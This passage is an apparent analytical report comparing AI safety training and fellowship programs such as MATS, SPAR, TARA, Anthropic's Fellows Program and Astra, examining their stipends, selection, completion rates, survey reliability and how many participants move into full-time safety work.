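However, the nine can't all be counted as people TARA moved into safety careers. A place at SPAR counts as a success, although SPAR is another part-time program. Part-time roles may count too, and one role may be at TARA itself, where Zac Broeren, a graduate of the first round, became the technical program manager. TARA also hasn't published how many of the nine were already doing safety work when they enrolled. The organizers meant the course to prepare people for programs such as MATS and LASR, so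 a fellowship is the next step they intended. ARENA's reports include no matching one-year figure, so nobody can yet say whether its five weeks in London lead to more jobs than TARA's 14 Saturdays.

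## The Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra: full-time programs whose hosts can hire

Anthropic employees supervise participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the company may hire those participants afterward. The Astra Fellowship is similar. Its mentors come from many organizations that hire safety researchers, and participants work in an office where researchers from those organizations spend time. By contrast, someone who finishes ARENA without a job has to persuade an employer who has never seen them work.

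### Four months with Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic announced its program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. They would work full-time with its researchers for six months, and Anthropic wanted each to finish with an AI safety paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic said it was starting the program because many talented engineers and researchers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it, and because it had found in about a dozen outside collaborations over the previous year that supporting such people sped up its own safety work.

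The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Mentors propose ideas for experiments, and participants choose a project and shape it with their mentors. One team had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only if both came from the same base model. Another team built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

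Anthropic does not offer part-time places. The original announcement allowed participants to have other obligations, such as coursework, if they could spend 40 hours a week on research. Anthropic did not explain this rule, but a first-author paper would be hard to finish within six months in fewer hours. Anthropic's 2026 postings require applicants to be available full-time for four months.

Anthropic is more flexible about location and length of stay. It accepts some remote participants, and in its posting for the January 2027 economics and policy track, it invites people who can't stay for all four months to apply anyway and explain why.

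For the cohorts starting in mid-2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States (about $67,000 over four months) and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend in the economics and policy posting is $4,615 a week. Even the lower rate comes to about $200,000 a year, similar to the Amazon salary that Matthew Khoriaty turned down to join Pivotal. People with a mortgage or children can therefore afford this program more easily than most others. But taking a place is weaker evidence of commitment to AI safety when it doesn't involve a pay cut.

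Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, but they must be fluent in Python. They must also already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for the program. This excludes many people who could join SPAR from home.

Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career professionals changing fields. By September 2026, the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering was recommending the program to recent graduates and students about to graduate.

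### Astra's office in Berkeley

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs Astra. It also managed applications and interviews for Anthropic's mid-2026 cohorts and hosted the participants based in Berkeley. Some mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI appear on Astra's list through their own companies' fellowships.

Astra has an empirical stream for machine learning experiments and a strategy and governance stream for questions such as how governments and companies should prepare for advanced AI. Participants in both meet weekly with a mentor and with a research manager. Both streams are full-time, and Constellation doesn't explain why. International students in the United States can join on the work permission attached to their degree (curricular practical training) only if it is for full-time work.

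| | Anthropic Fellows Program | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months, possible extension | 5 months |
| Hours | 40 a week | Full-time |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week for mid-2026 cohorts | $8,400 a month |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month in the empirical stream |
| Place | Shared offices in Berkeley and London, or remote | Berkeley, with a second site in London; remote in rare cases |
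| Visas | No sponsorship | Support for J-1 and student visas |

Astra pays about half as much per month as the Anthropic Fellows Program, but it is open to people who need a visa. Neither program requires previous AI safety work, although the strategy stream looks for people who already know the subject well.

When Constellation advertised the first cohort in 2023, a reader asked how Astra differed from MATS. One person replied that four researchers were mentoring in both programs. Another thought the main differences were the other mentors and the location, where Astra participants could talk to researchers who regularly worked at Constellation. Constellation now counts more than 300 visits a week from people in the field. It also has staff who help participants find jobs, and it advises those who want to start an organization.

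### Who published and who got a job

Anthropic says more than 65% of participants, at least 130 people, have published work from their time in the program. In its early 2026 postings, Anthropic said more than 80% produced papers in "previous cohorts," but its later economics and policy posting for January 2027 attributes the 80% to just one earlier cohort. The 65% covers everyone since early 2025, probably including people who had not yet finished, and "published work" may include more than papers. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to the whole program, but it doesn't show that later participants did worse.

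Anthropic reported in its January 2026 posting, and again in March, that more than 40% of participants in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In a later announcement, it reported that more than 35% of participants from past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. The first figure counts offers rather than hires, so both can be true if some participants declined their offers.

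Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in those past cohorts. If there were 200, more than 70 would have joined the company, but some of the 200 were probably still in the program. Anthropic also says it has helped many others get safety jobs elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation had planned for about 20 people in that cohort, so over 80% would mean at least 17, and each person would shift the figure by about five percentage points.

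The first cohort's program was also shorter, running 12 weeks from January to April 2024, and its members have had more than two years to find work. Constellation doesn't say how many already had safety jobs when they applied, or how many joined their mentor's organization. It does say that many current participants are "expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra."

Some Astra fellows have gone on to work for their hosts. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterward. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, got a job there and now runs a team. He has also become an Astra mentor. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, and helped found the AI Futures Project rather than taking jobs with a host. Constellation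 chose these examples to advertise the program, so they may not be typical.

### A long work trial

Employers usually decide whether to hire a researcher based on an application, a few interviews and perhaps a work test lasting a few hours or days. By the time a participant has worked 40 hours a week for four months, Anthropic's researchers have seen nearly 700 hours of their work. The researchers know how the participant chooses experiments and responds when a result turns out to be wrong, and whether they enjoy working together.

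Anthropic doesn't promise participants a job, but its early 2026 postings describe strong performance as a sign that someone may fit in at the company. The program is therefore also a long work trial, during which participants can judge Anthropic too. They aren't Anthropic employees, so they can leave at the end without resigning.

Participants in other programs usually leave with a write-up and a reference, which give a new employer less information than the mentor has. A paper with five authors doesn't show who had the main idea, and a mentor's praise is hard to interpret without knowing how often that mentor gives it. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising people out of the field. Its proposals included standardized evaluations by mentors, which would make references easier to compare,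 though an employer would still have to trust someone else's judgment. Mentors at MATS and SPAR may also work for organizations that are hiring, so the two kinds of program differ only in degree.

A fellowship at Anthropic doesn't test everything that a job there requires. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems, and someone can write an excellent paper with public tools and still have trouble working in a large company's code. MATS proposed giving people in training access to production codebases, the code behind an organization's products.

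At mid-2026 rates, Anthropic spends about $127,000 per participant on the stipend and computing, not counting mentors' time. If 35% of participants join the company, that is about $360,000 per hire. This would be a high price for recruitment alone, but it may be reasonable because Anthropic also gets the research, including work by people it doesn't hire.

The main risk for participants is that they give up a job and don't get another. More than half of Anthropic's participants have not received an offer from the company. A rejection after four months might count against someone more than one after an interview, because the employer had more evidence. But other employers can see that most participants aren't hired, and Anthropic may have had no vacancy on the right team. A SPAR participant who hears nothing from their mentor's employer usually still has their job or university place. The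 mentor has also seen much less of their work, about 130 hours at 10 hours a week.

### Choosing participants as one would choose employees

Anthropic's selection process for the program resembles hiring. Its January 2026 posting lists an application, a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. The company looked for people who program well, turn ideas into working code quickly, communicate clearly, enjoy fast-paced collaborative work and would be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic.

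Many participants would therefore have been strong candidates for a job before the program began. If the second-hand acceptance rate of about 1.6% is right, Anthropic chooses from roughly 60 applicants for each place. It also prefers people who want to work there, so fewer will refuse an offer. Given this selection, one would expect a high hiring rate even if participants learned nothing in the four months.

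If 35 of 100 participants joined Anthropic, and 20 of them would have been hired there within a year by applying directly, the program would account for 15 hires. Nobody outside the company can determine the real number. Anthropic could estimate it by counting how many narrowly rejected applicants it later hired anyway, much as MATS could with its waitlist.

The program may have drawn some participants into AI safety who would otherwise have worked on something else. In the original announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was just as interested in people new to the field as in those who knew it. Without the program, a good engineer might still have found work at an AI company, but on making its models faster or more capable. Anthropic hasn't published how many participants had worked on safety before, so the size of this effect is also unknown.

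Selection probably affects Astra's 80% as well. Applicants to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* take a coding test and work tests, then have an interview. They must give at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its network. The preferred qualifications for the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* include experience in grantmaking or in research on how the overall transition to advanced AI could go. An applicant with that experience and a reference from Constellation's network may already work in AI safety, and would then belong to the baseline.

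### Does this steer people toward AI companies?

Some people in the field think nobody concerned about advanced AI should join a company trying to build it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about work at these companies, criticizes the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours for recommending that talented, idealistic people join them and for advertising some jobs that aren't focused on safety. On this view, safety researchers lend the companies respectability and make the race to build more powerful AI easier to accept.

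The objection is stronger against a company's own fellowship than against a job advertisement. By the time an offer comes, participants have spent four months on good pay with the people who would be their colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* notes that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risks. The nonprofit's overall recommendation is "it's complicated." It believes a job at such a company is the best option for some of its readers, but warns that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful.

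Anthropic has also started using "fellowship" for work that isn't mainly about safety. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two new four-month programs in which scientists, philosophers and other scholars will help Anthropic's model Claude reason better about hard problems. They pay between $100,000 and $167,000, compared with about $80,000 for the economics and policy track. These programs are separate from the safety fellowship, so their results shouldn't be counted in its figures. But people who come to Anthropic to work on safety will also find well-paid capabilities work there.

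Defenders of safety work inside companies reply that research only reduces risk if it affects the systems people use, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* argues. Researchers outside a company have to hope that someone inside reads their work, finds it convincing and acts on it, whereas researchers inside can directly influence decisions about releasing a model. If the company publishes the research, other developers can use it as well.

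One of Anthropic's own examples supports part of this reply. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the work became a key part of its protections for models at AI Safety Level 3, a level in its safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. However, the fellow did this by working closely with the company without being an employee, so the example is a better argument for the fellowship than for taking a permanent job afterward.

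The objection is weaker against Astra, whose alumni work at nonprofits and government institutes as well as at AI companies. Constellation could show how much weaker by publishing how many went to each kind of employer. Anthropic's program can't offer the same range of employers, since the host is an AI company and its early 2026 postings asked for people interested in working there. Applicants who are undecided about AI companies would benefit from talking to critics and other employers before the four months end, while turning down an offer is still easy.

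## Reach, completion and project depth compared

The Anthropic and Astra programs are open only to people who can set aside their other commitments for four or five months. The organizers of part-time programs think this excludes many good candidates. In *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, TARA's organizers describe skilled engineers and researchers as "locked out" of full-time programs overseas because they can't pause their careers or leave their families for months. If most part-time participants had no full-time alternative, it would be unfair to fault part-time programs for falling short of MATS.

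### Who can take a place

Someone with a job could perhaps cover ARENA's five weeks with saved-up and unpaid leave, but 12 weeks at MATS or five months at Astra usually means resigning. A SPAR project at 10 hours a week can be done alongside a 40-hour job, but that means working 50 hours a week for three months.

Parents may gain less from the part-time format than expected. They avoid moving abroad, but the work falls on evenings and weekends, when their children are at home. TARA takes up 14 Saturdays, and a parent needs childcare for each one.

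Students have the most choice. They can join SPAR's spring round during the semester without pausing their degrees, and many are free to work full-time in summer. A student who picks SPAR over MATS may prefer it or may not have got into MATS.

Remote programs reach people who can't get to London or Berkeley because of distance or visas. SPAR's fall 2025 participants came from 55 countries. But many people who join online live near the centers of the field. AIS Collab Germany runs an introductory AI safety course, mostly in online groups. Of the 234 participants in a 2025 round, 32 lived in London, more than anywhere else, followed by 15 in Paris and 12 in Berlin. Three lived in Abuja and two in Kigali.

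### How many could have gone full-time?

TARA's organizers have not reported how many of their first 21 participants could have left home for a full-time program. About 45% had full-time jobs, so more than half would not have had to give one up. TARA later counted places at LASR, a full-time program in London, among its graduates' successes, so at least one graduate was evidently able to go.

The best evidence comes from the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, which offered both formats at once. In summer 2025 it taught the ARENA curriculum remotely for five weeks, then brought its participants to Finland for a week of project work. Full-time participants covered all the material, while part-time participants covered a subset that the teacher chose with each of them. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, the organizers write that the teacher hesitated to offer the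 part-time track because he knew how strenuous the material was. He later called it completely the right choice, since the bootcamp would otherwise have lost talented and motivated people.

About half of the 12 participants were on the part-time track. Their main obstacle was probably the hours, since nobody on either track had to move for the first five weeks. The other half were free to work full-time but had joined a mostly remote program without a stipend. Some of them may have had family or visa problems, and some may have applied to ARENA and been turned down.

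Full-time programs also don't suit everyone who wants to join one. In each of ARENA's two 2026 rounds, some of the people selected could not come, and many others in their position presumably never apply.

"Locked out" can also mean that a full-time program would have rejected the applicant. EleutherAI, a volunteer community that does open-source AI research, held the remote Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025. One participant went straight from it to MATS. He thought the event had made him look like an aspiring researcher with a lot of mathematics rather than a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". He could evidently work full-time, but he had lacked a record that would get him admitted.

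A reasonable guess is that half of part-time participants could not have gone full-time in the same months, but this rests on two groups totaling 33 people. The share could be higher at a program that offers only part-time places, because people who are free all week have less reason to apply, and lower where most participants are students. Programs could settle the matter by asking on the application form whether applicants would accept a paid full-time place in another city for the same dates. The Finnish organizers asked candidates about their plan B, but they used the answers to select participants, which gave candidates a reason to play down their alternatives.

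Introductory part-time courses seem to reach some people who would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. In AIS Collab Germany's surveys, about half of the 18 respondents in winter 2023 and about a quarter of the 8 in summer 2024 said they would not have done so without the course.

### Completion rates side by side

EleutherAI, the Finnish bootcamp and AIS Collab Germany have all published dropout or completion figures.

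The organizers of the Summer of Open AI Research had no budget and little time to prepare. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500 in two weeks and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 people (70%) were still active at the end. With about 12 people per project, the two that stopped could account for about 24 of the 43 people lost. In that case, about 84% of the people on the other ten projects stayed, and more than half of the losses came from projects stopping rather than individuals quitting. EleutherAI called the rate surprisingly decent and expected a lower one the next year. It didn't report weekly hours, but at least one participant worked in industry, and the organizers had planned something like a hackathon.

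The Finnish organizers aimed to keep dropout to at most 33%, which people who had run similar programs told them would be respectable. Actual dropout was 8%, consistent with one of the 13 people who had accepted places leaving. The organizers don't say which track that person was on.

AIS Collab Germany asks for two to three hours a week, far less than a research program. Participants read, meet in weekly discussion groups and can do an optional project. In winter 2023, attendance started at about 90% and fell to about 40% by the eighth week. In summer 2024, it started at about 78%, dropped to 38% by the sixth or seventh week and recovered to 48% at the end. The organizers counted 30 people as completing the winter course and 38 as completing the summer one. If the percentages refer to everyone who came at least once, both figures are higher than attendance at the last session, so participants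 could evidently miss some sessions and still finish.

| Program | Format | Finished | Rate | What counted as finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time, about 45% remote | 36 of 36 | 100% | Working full-time until the end |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | Full-time, in person | 26 of 27 | 96% | Staying for the whole program |
| Finnish bootcamp, 2025 | Full-time and part-time tracks, remote plus one week in person | 12 of 13 | 92% | Not leaving |
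| TARA, 2025 | Saturdays, in person | 19 of 21 | 90% | 10 of 14 Saturdays and a project |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Full-time, mostly in person | At least 56 of 63 | At least 89% | A mentor's evaluation, used here as a substitute |
| EleutherAI, 2025 | Remote, hours not stated | 99 of 142 | 70% | Still active at the end |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 2–3 hours a week, mostly online | 38 of 60 | 63% | Not defined |
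| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 2–3 hours a week, mostly online | 30 of 63 | 48% | Not defined |
| SPAR | Part-time, remote | – | – | Written reports required |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time, online | – | – | Team presentations |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, Astra | Full-time | – | – | – |

Completion rates don't divide neatly between full-time and part-time programs. TARA's rate is close to ARENA's. If their participants were random samples, standard 95% intervals would be 71% to 97% for TARA and 82% to 99% for ARENA. The lowest rates were for an introductory course that required very little of participants and an open event run by volunteers.

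The missing figures in the table matter more than the differences between the reported ones. The table has no completion rates for SPAR or AI Safety Camp, so EleutherAI's 70% is the only figure for unpaid remote research. If SPAR lost participants at the same rate, about 120 of the 400 or more people in its spring 2026 round would have left early. The true number is probably smaller, because SPAR's mentors pick each participant individually and SPAR requires reports, but nobody outside SPAR can check this.

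Completion rates also depend heavily on who is counted. In winter 2023, 118 people applied to AIS Collab Germany, more than 95% confirmed, and 55 never came to a session. The completion rate was 48% among those who came to at least one session, but 25% among all applicants. For ARENA, counting from the 30 offers it made lowers the rate from 96% to 87%. Someone who withdraws from ARENA in advance does less harm than a no-show, since the organizers can offer the place to someone else, but a funder who wants to know how many offers lead to a trained person needs the lower figure.

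### Doctoral students

The samples for AI safety programs are very small, whereas governments have followed thousands of part-time and full-time research students for a decade. *PhD research degrees* (2007), from the council that then funded English universities (HEFCE), tracked 18,469 people who started doctorates in the United Kingdom in 1996–97. The Australian Department of Education's *Higher Degrees by Research Completions Cohort Analysis, 2007-2017* gives similar figures for domestic students, including those on research master's degrees.

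| Students | Measured after | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, started 1996–97 | 7 years | 72% | 35% |
| UK, started 1996–97 | 10 years | 76% | 48% |
| Australia, started 2009 | 9 years | 70.6% | 44.1% |

Newer English figures look much better but measure something else. Block, in *Universities continue to fail the non-traditional part-time mature PhD student*, uses the regulator's dashboard to report that 91.4% of full-time and 72.7% of part-time research students completed. According to the Office for Students' *Student outcomes data*, the regulator also counts students as completing if they are still studying four years after they started, or six years for part-time students. Block's conclusion that close to 30% of part-time students fail therefore covers only people who had left by then, and some of the remaining 72.7% will leave later. The regulator also expects a gap,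 and the Office for Students' *Student outcomes* sets its minimum completion rate for research degrees at 75% for full-time students and 60% for part-time ones.

In two countries, the share of research students who had finished after nine or ten years was 26 to 28 percentage points lower for part-time students than for full-time students. Some of that gap comes from who studies part-time. In the British data, 71% of part-time students were over 30 when they started, compared with 27% of full-time students, and older students finished less often in both groups. Among students who started full-time, 78% of those who stayed full-time finished, compared with 68% of those who switched to part-time. Among students who started part-time, 46% of those who stayed part-time finished, compared with 62% of those who switched to full-time. Circumstances probably explain part of these differences too,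 since a student who runs out of money may switch to part-time and one who wins a grant may switch to full-time.

The size of the gap doesn't apply to a three-month program. A doctorate takes years, during which people change jobs, have children or fall ill. By the summer of 2005, about nine years after they started, 41% of the British part-time students had stopped without a doctorate, or about one student in a hundred every three months. EleutherAI lost 30% of its participants in about a month. Doctoral students have a degree to lose and have gone through a long admission process, while a volunteer on a summer project can leave without penalty. HEFCE also left out students who never got beyond their first year, whereas short programs seem to lose people in the first weeks.

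The comparison is more useful for projects that continue after a program ends. A team that meets in the evenings for a year to finish a paper is in much the same position as a part-time doctoral student, except that its members don't earn a degree. The British figures also show that part-time students take longer to finish. Between the seventh and tenth years, the completion rate rose by 13 points for part-time students and by only 4 for full-time ones. Counting papers on the last day of a program will therefore miss more of them if the program is part-time.

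### What keeps people in

No program has randomly assigned participants to a stipend, a deposit or a shared office. The only evidence comes from programs that differ in several ways at once, but it still rules out some simple explanations.

TARA and the Finnish bootcamp paid participants no salary, and about nine in ten stayed. Money may matter more when the work lasts longer, as in the MATS extension, where everyone had a grant. Doctoral funding gives a rough idea of how much it matters. About 80% of full-time British doctoral students with Research Council funding finished, compared with about 75% of the others. In Australia, 22.1% of students with both a living allowance and a fee subsidy had finished after four years, compared with 17.8% of those with neither. Funders choose promising students, so the money itself probably accounts for less than these four or five percentage points. On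 that evidence, the $1,000 stipends that AI Safety Camp wanted to pay would keep only a few people from leaving.

Strict selection isn't essential either, since TARA admitted 46% of its applicants without interviews. But admitting nearly everyone seems to go badly. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024, and 22 of them never showed up. The Finnish organizers interviewed about 25 of their 80 or so applicants, and asked about their other commitments and whether they would pay for their own flight to Finland. Paying for the flight probably worked much like TARA's deposit, though it cost most people more.

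AIS Collab Germany's groups met every week but still lost about half their members, so weekly meetings alone are not enough to prevent dropout. Survey respondents rated the feeling of community at about 9 out of 10, so the groups were probably friendly enough, at least for those who stayed. But no exercises were mandatory, and missing a session didn't disrupt anyone else's work. Fewer than five people submitted a project in the first round, and two did in the second. The organizers now want to make exercises and final projects mandatory, explain the time commitment more clearly to applicants, and group people who are free at the same times. The last change suggests that some members left because of schedule conflicts.

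The Finnish bootcamp put far more effort into individual participants. The teacher was online for three or four hours a day and kept in regular contact with everyone. Several participants were very stressed. A short conversation usually helped, and he sometimes reduced the agreed workload, which the organizers thought much better than having someone quit. Other participants can't have been the main reason people stayed, because their time zones were up to 16 hours apart and they worked at different speeds, so they pair programmed only a few times. But the in-person week came last, and anyone who left early would have missed it.

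If the teacher was online 15 to 20 hours a week for 13 people, giving SPAR's 400 participants the same attention would take 12 to 15 full-time staff, so SPAR has to rely on its mentors to notice who is struggling.

Working in one place makes absences obvious, which probably explains some of ARENA's and TARA's results. But nearly half of the MATS extension was remote, and nobody left. The most likely explanation for all these cases is that people stay when they would lose something by leaving, or when someone they know would notice, such as a colleague in the same office or a mentor who asks about last week's results.

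### A paper that needs 400 hours

Suppose a short paper takes one person 400 hours, including 20 hours to learn the background. A full-time participant and a team of four who each work 10 hours a week both put in 40 hours a week, so based on hours alone, both would finish in ten weeks.

In practice, neither spends all 40 hours on the paper. If the full-time participant spends five hours a week in seminars and in meetings with the mentor and research manager, the remaining 35 hours a week are enough to finish the paper in 11.4 weeks, just within a 12-week program.

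Each team member might spend an hour a week in the team meeting, an hour reading messages and other members' work, and an hour and a half remembering where things stood after several days away. That leaves 6.5 hours each, or 26 for the team. Three more people also have to learn the background, which adds 60 hours and brings the total to 460. The team would take 17.7 weeks to finish, longer than SPAR's 13-week rounds or AI Safety Camp's 14-week ones.

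| Who does the work | Useful hours a week | Total needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-time participant | 35 | 400 | 11.4 |
| Team of four, 2 hours lost per person, background known | 32 | 400 | 12.5 |
| Team of four, 3.5 hours lost per person | 26 | 460 | 17.7 |
| The same team, one member leaves after week 6 | 26, then 19.5 | 460 | 21.6 |

These losses are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them. One rough check comes from the 2024 dispute over AI Safety Camp, in which the 2023 team's post had taken 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the critic's, by each side's estimate of its own work. In the example, the team that works for 17.7 weeks puts in 708 hours in total and the full-time participant 457, a ratio of about 1.5. The comparison with the dispute makes full-time work look slightly better than it is, because the critic also knew more than the team.

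How quickly a team finishes depends on whether the work can be divided. If four people can each test a different model or write a quarter of a benchmark's questions, the team in the second row finishes within a SPAR round. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, three people wait while one works. Slow computing narrows the gap between full-time and part-time participants. When a training run takes three days, the full-time participant has to find something else to do, while a part-time participant would have been at work or in class anyway.

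Which format makes better use of a mentor's time depends on what the mentor wants. The median MATS participant in winter 2023–24 reported two hours a week from their mentor, or about 23 hours over 11.4 weeks. Over 17.7 weeks, even the SPAR minimum of two hours a week adds up to 35 hours, and five hours a week adds up to 88. For a mentor who mainly wants the paper, the full-time participant is the better choice, at least if someone else pays the stipend, which is about $18,300 at the current MATS rate. A SPAR team of four takes more of the mentor's time but gives four people some research experience, for as little as nine hours of the mentor's time per person.

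A part-time team that meets its mentor weekly also gets about 18 chances to correct course during the project, compared with 11 for the full-time participant. But someone who shares an office with other researchers can ask a question the same afternoon, while a part-time participant who gets stuck on a Tuesday evening may lose the rest of that week's hours.

A 400-hour paper is small by the standards of full-time programs. Three or four people at LASR Labs spend 13 weeks on one paper, or 1,560 to 2,080 hours in total, and participants who stayed for the 2024 MATS extension had more than 1,000 hours each. A 1,000-hour project would take the full-time participant in the example 29 weeks and the team 41. A team that has to stay together for nine months will very likely lose someone, and the fourth row of the table shows the effect of losing a member. Adding people helps less than it seems to,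 because the number of pairs who may need to coordinate rises from six in a team of four to 45 in a team of ten.

Volunteer projects can produce small papers. The ten projects that EleutherAI kept going had about ten people each, so if everyone worked 10 hours a week for four weeks, each project received about 400 hours. Some participants kept working after the event, often for several months, so some projects probably received well over 400 hours. Conference workshops accepted at least four papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved. The four papers list 27 authors, possibly including mentors, while 99 people finished the program. Their subjects include piano music and audio compression, and only the one on reducing false statements by language models is close to AI safety.

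Publication rates can't show which format leads to deeper projects, because the programs count different things. SPAR counts projects when it says that most lead to a paper or preprint, while Anthropic's 65% is a share of people. If one member of a four-person team writes most of a paper, all four can still be listed as authors and counted as published.

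## Whether part-time participants move into full-time safety work

A project may change its participants' careers even if the team runs out of time to finish its paper. To find out, an organizer has to record what people were doing when they applied and check again a year or two later. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, did both for its 2022 alignment course.

### BlueDot's follow-up

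The course was introductory. Participants did set readings and discussed them in facilitated groups, so it was closer to AIS Collab Germany's course than to a SPAR project. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, designed the curriculum. Two people then working at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the course. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of about £440 per student.

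BlueDot used applicants' CVs or LinkedIn profiles, along with their descriptions of their AI safety experience and career plans, to estimate that 18 of the 342 alumni (5%) already worked on AI safety when they applied. In January 2024, it surveyed the alumni and searched each person's LinkedIn profile, personal website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It concluded that 123 of them (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%) now worked on AI safety roughly full-time.

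As with Kairos's search, people with no public profile were probably counted as working elsewhere. The organizers may also have counted a few people as working in AI safety when their main job was something else. BlueDot hasn't published its criteria.

The 342 people in BlueDot's follow-up had received offers, but some may never have taken the course. In 2022 the organizers didn't know who came to each session, because most facilitators ignored the attendance form. At AIS Collab Germany, between a quarter and a half of applicants dropped out before their first session. If a quarter of BlueDot's 342 also dropped out that early, about 85 people in the follow-up never took the course. Some of them may be among the 123 people BlueDot calls graduates.

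The number of people in the field rose by 105. According to BlueDot Impact, 85 of them had expressed interest in an AI safety career when they applied. The other 20 had not, and had either planned another career or made no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. However, the conclusion of its post credits the course with all 20.

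Twenty people are 6% of those with offers, close to the 8% of AI Safety Camp participants who, in Holton and Yagudin's assessment, had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. The course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 (roughly $10,000) for each of the 20. If "most" means 12 people, the cost is about £12,500 each.

These 20 are the best available evidence that a part-time program can bring people into the field, though some of them might have entered it anyway. Anyone who applies for an alignment course already has some interest in the subject. A student with no career plan in January 2022 could easily have formed one by 2024, since ChatGPT came out in between and made AI a much more common topic. BlueDot also doesn't say how many of the 342 had expressed no interest. The 20 would be half of that group if it had 40 people, but only a tenth if it had 200.

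The other 85 wanted to work in AI safety before the course and had tentative plans for getting there. In the survey, alumni from this group said that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 85 replied or how much sooner they started. Even a modest speed-up would be valuable, because six months each would add up to more than 40 years of work. But these people were already heading for a growing field that had other ways in, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, so some of the 105, perhaps most, would have got there without the course.

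BlueDot could have estimated how many of the 105 participants who entered the field would have done so without the course. It had collected the same information from the 108 applicants it turned down, and it could have searched for them online in the same way. If 15% of the rejected applicants had entered the field by 2024, then about 49 of the 105 would probably have entered it without the course. The true number would be somewhat higher, assuming that BlueDot had turned down the weaker applicants.

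BlueDot now records attendance and which readings people finish, so a follow-up of a more recent course could exclude anyone who never attended. It could also compare people who finished the course with people who stopped early, although finishing is itself a sign of commitment.

### How far off the survey figures could be

Most other programs rely on surveys, and the missing replies leave a lot of room for error. MATS's 2024 survey got replies from 72 of about 157 alumni (46%). Of those 72, 56 were working on alignment, some of them independently. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

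The true share is unlikely to be at either end of the possible range. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as people who did, the share would be about 57%. Excluding independent researchers, the share with jobs or internships could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

Up to 37% of participants in winter 2023–24 told MATS that they would have done alignment research anyway, which is close to the bottom of the wider range (36–90%) for the share of alumni in the field. MATS may have added hardly anyone to the field if the share is 36%, or more than half of its participants if it is 90%. Both results are imprecise because the 37% figure comes from a later cohort and covers one winter instead of a career.

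A larger survey doesn't help if a smaller share of people reply. MATS received 123 answers in the third quarter of 2025 and warned that its respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, so the results show at best an upper limit. Its home page later counted more than 527 participants since 2021. If about 500 had taken part by the time of the survey, about a quarter replied. Even if 80% of respondents had reliably reported working in the field, the share of all alumni working in it could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

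The same calculation can be done for two part-time programs, AI Safety Camp and TARA. The camp's figure, from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin), includes people whose only AI safety work is side projects. TARA's figure includes people who won a fellowship.

| Program | In the field, among those counted | Everyone who took part | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
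|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 56 of 72 | About 157 | 36% | 90% |
| AI Safety Camp survey | 17 of 24 | 249 | 7% | 97% |
| TARA, after one year | 9 of 15 | 21 | 43% | 71% |

TARA's range falls within MATS's, which falls within AI Safety Camp's, so any of the three could have the highest share.

SPAR can't go in the table because the roughly 80 people Kairos traced to full-time jobs came from all its programs, not just SPAR. They are about 7% of everyone Kairos has trained, and the share would be higher if its search missed anyone.

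The rate of moving into full-time work is about five times as high for BlueDot's introductory course as for Kairos's programs, even though SPAR offers three months of supervised research. The difference probably comes from how they counted. BlueDot included anyone who seemed to do safety-motivated work roughly full-time, whereas Kairos included only jobs at organizations that met its high bar. BlueDot also waited two years, while many of Kairos's participants had finished only a few months earlier. Anthropic's figure of over 35% is even narrower in one respect, since it covers only people who joined the company that had been supervising them.

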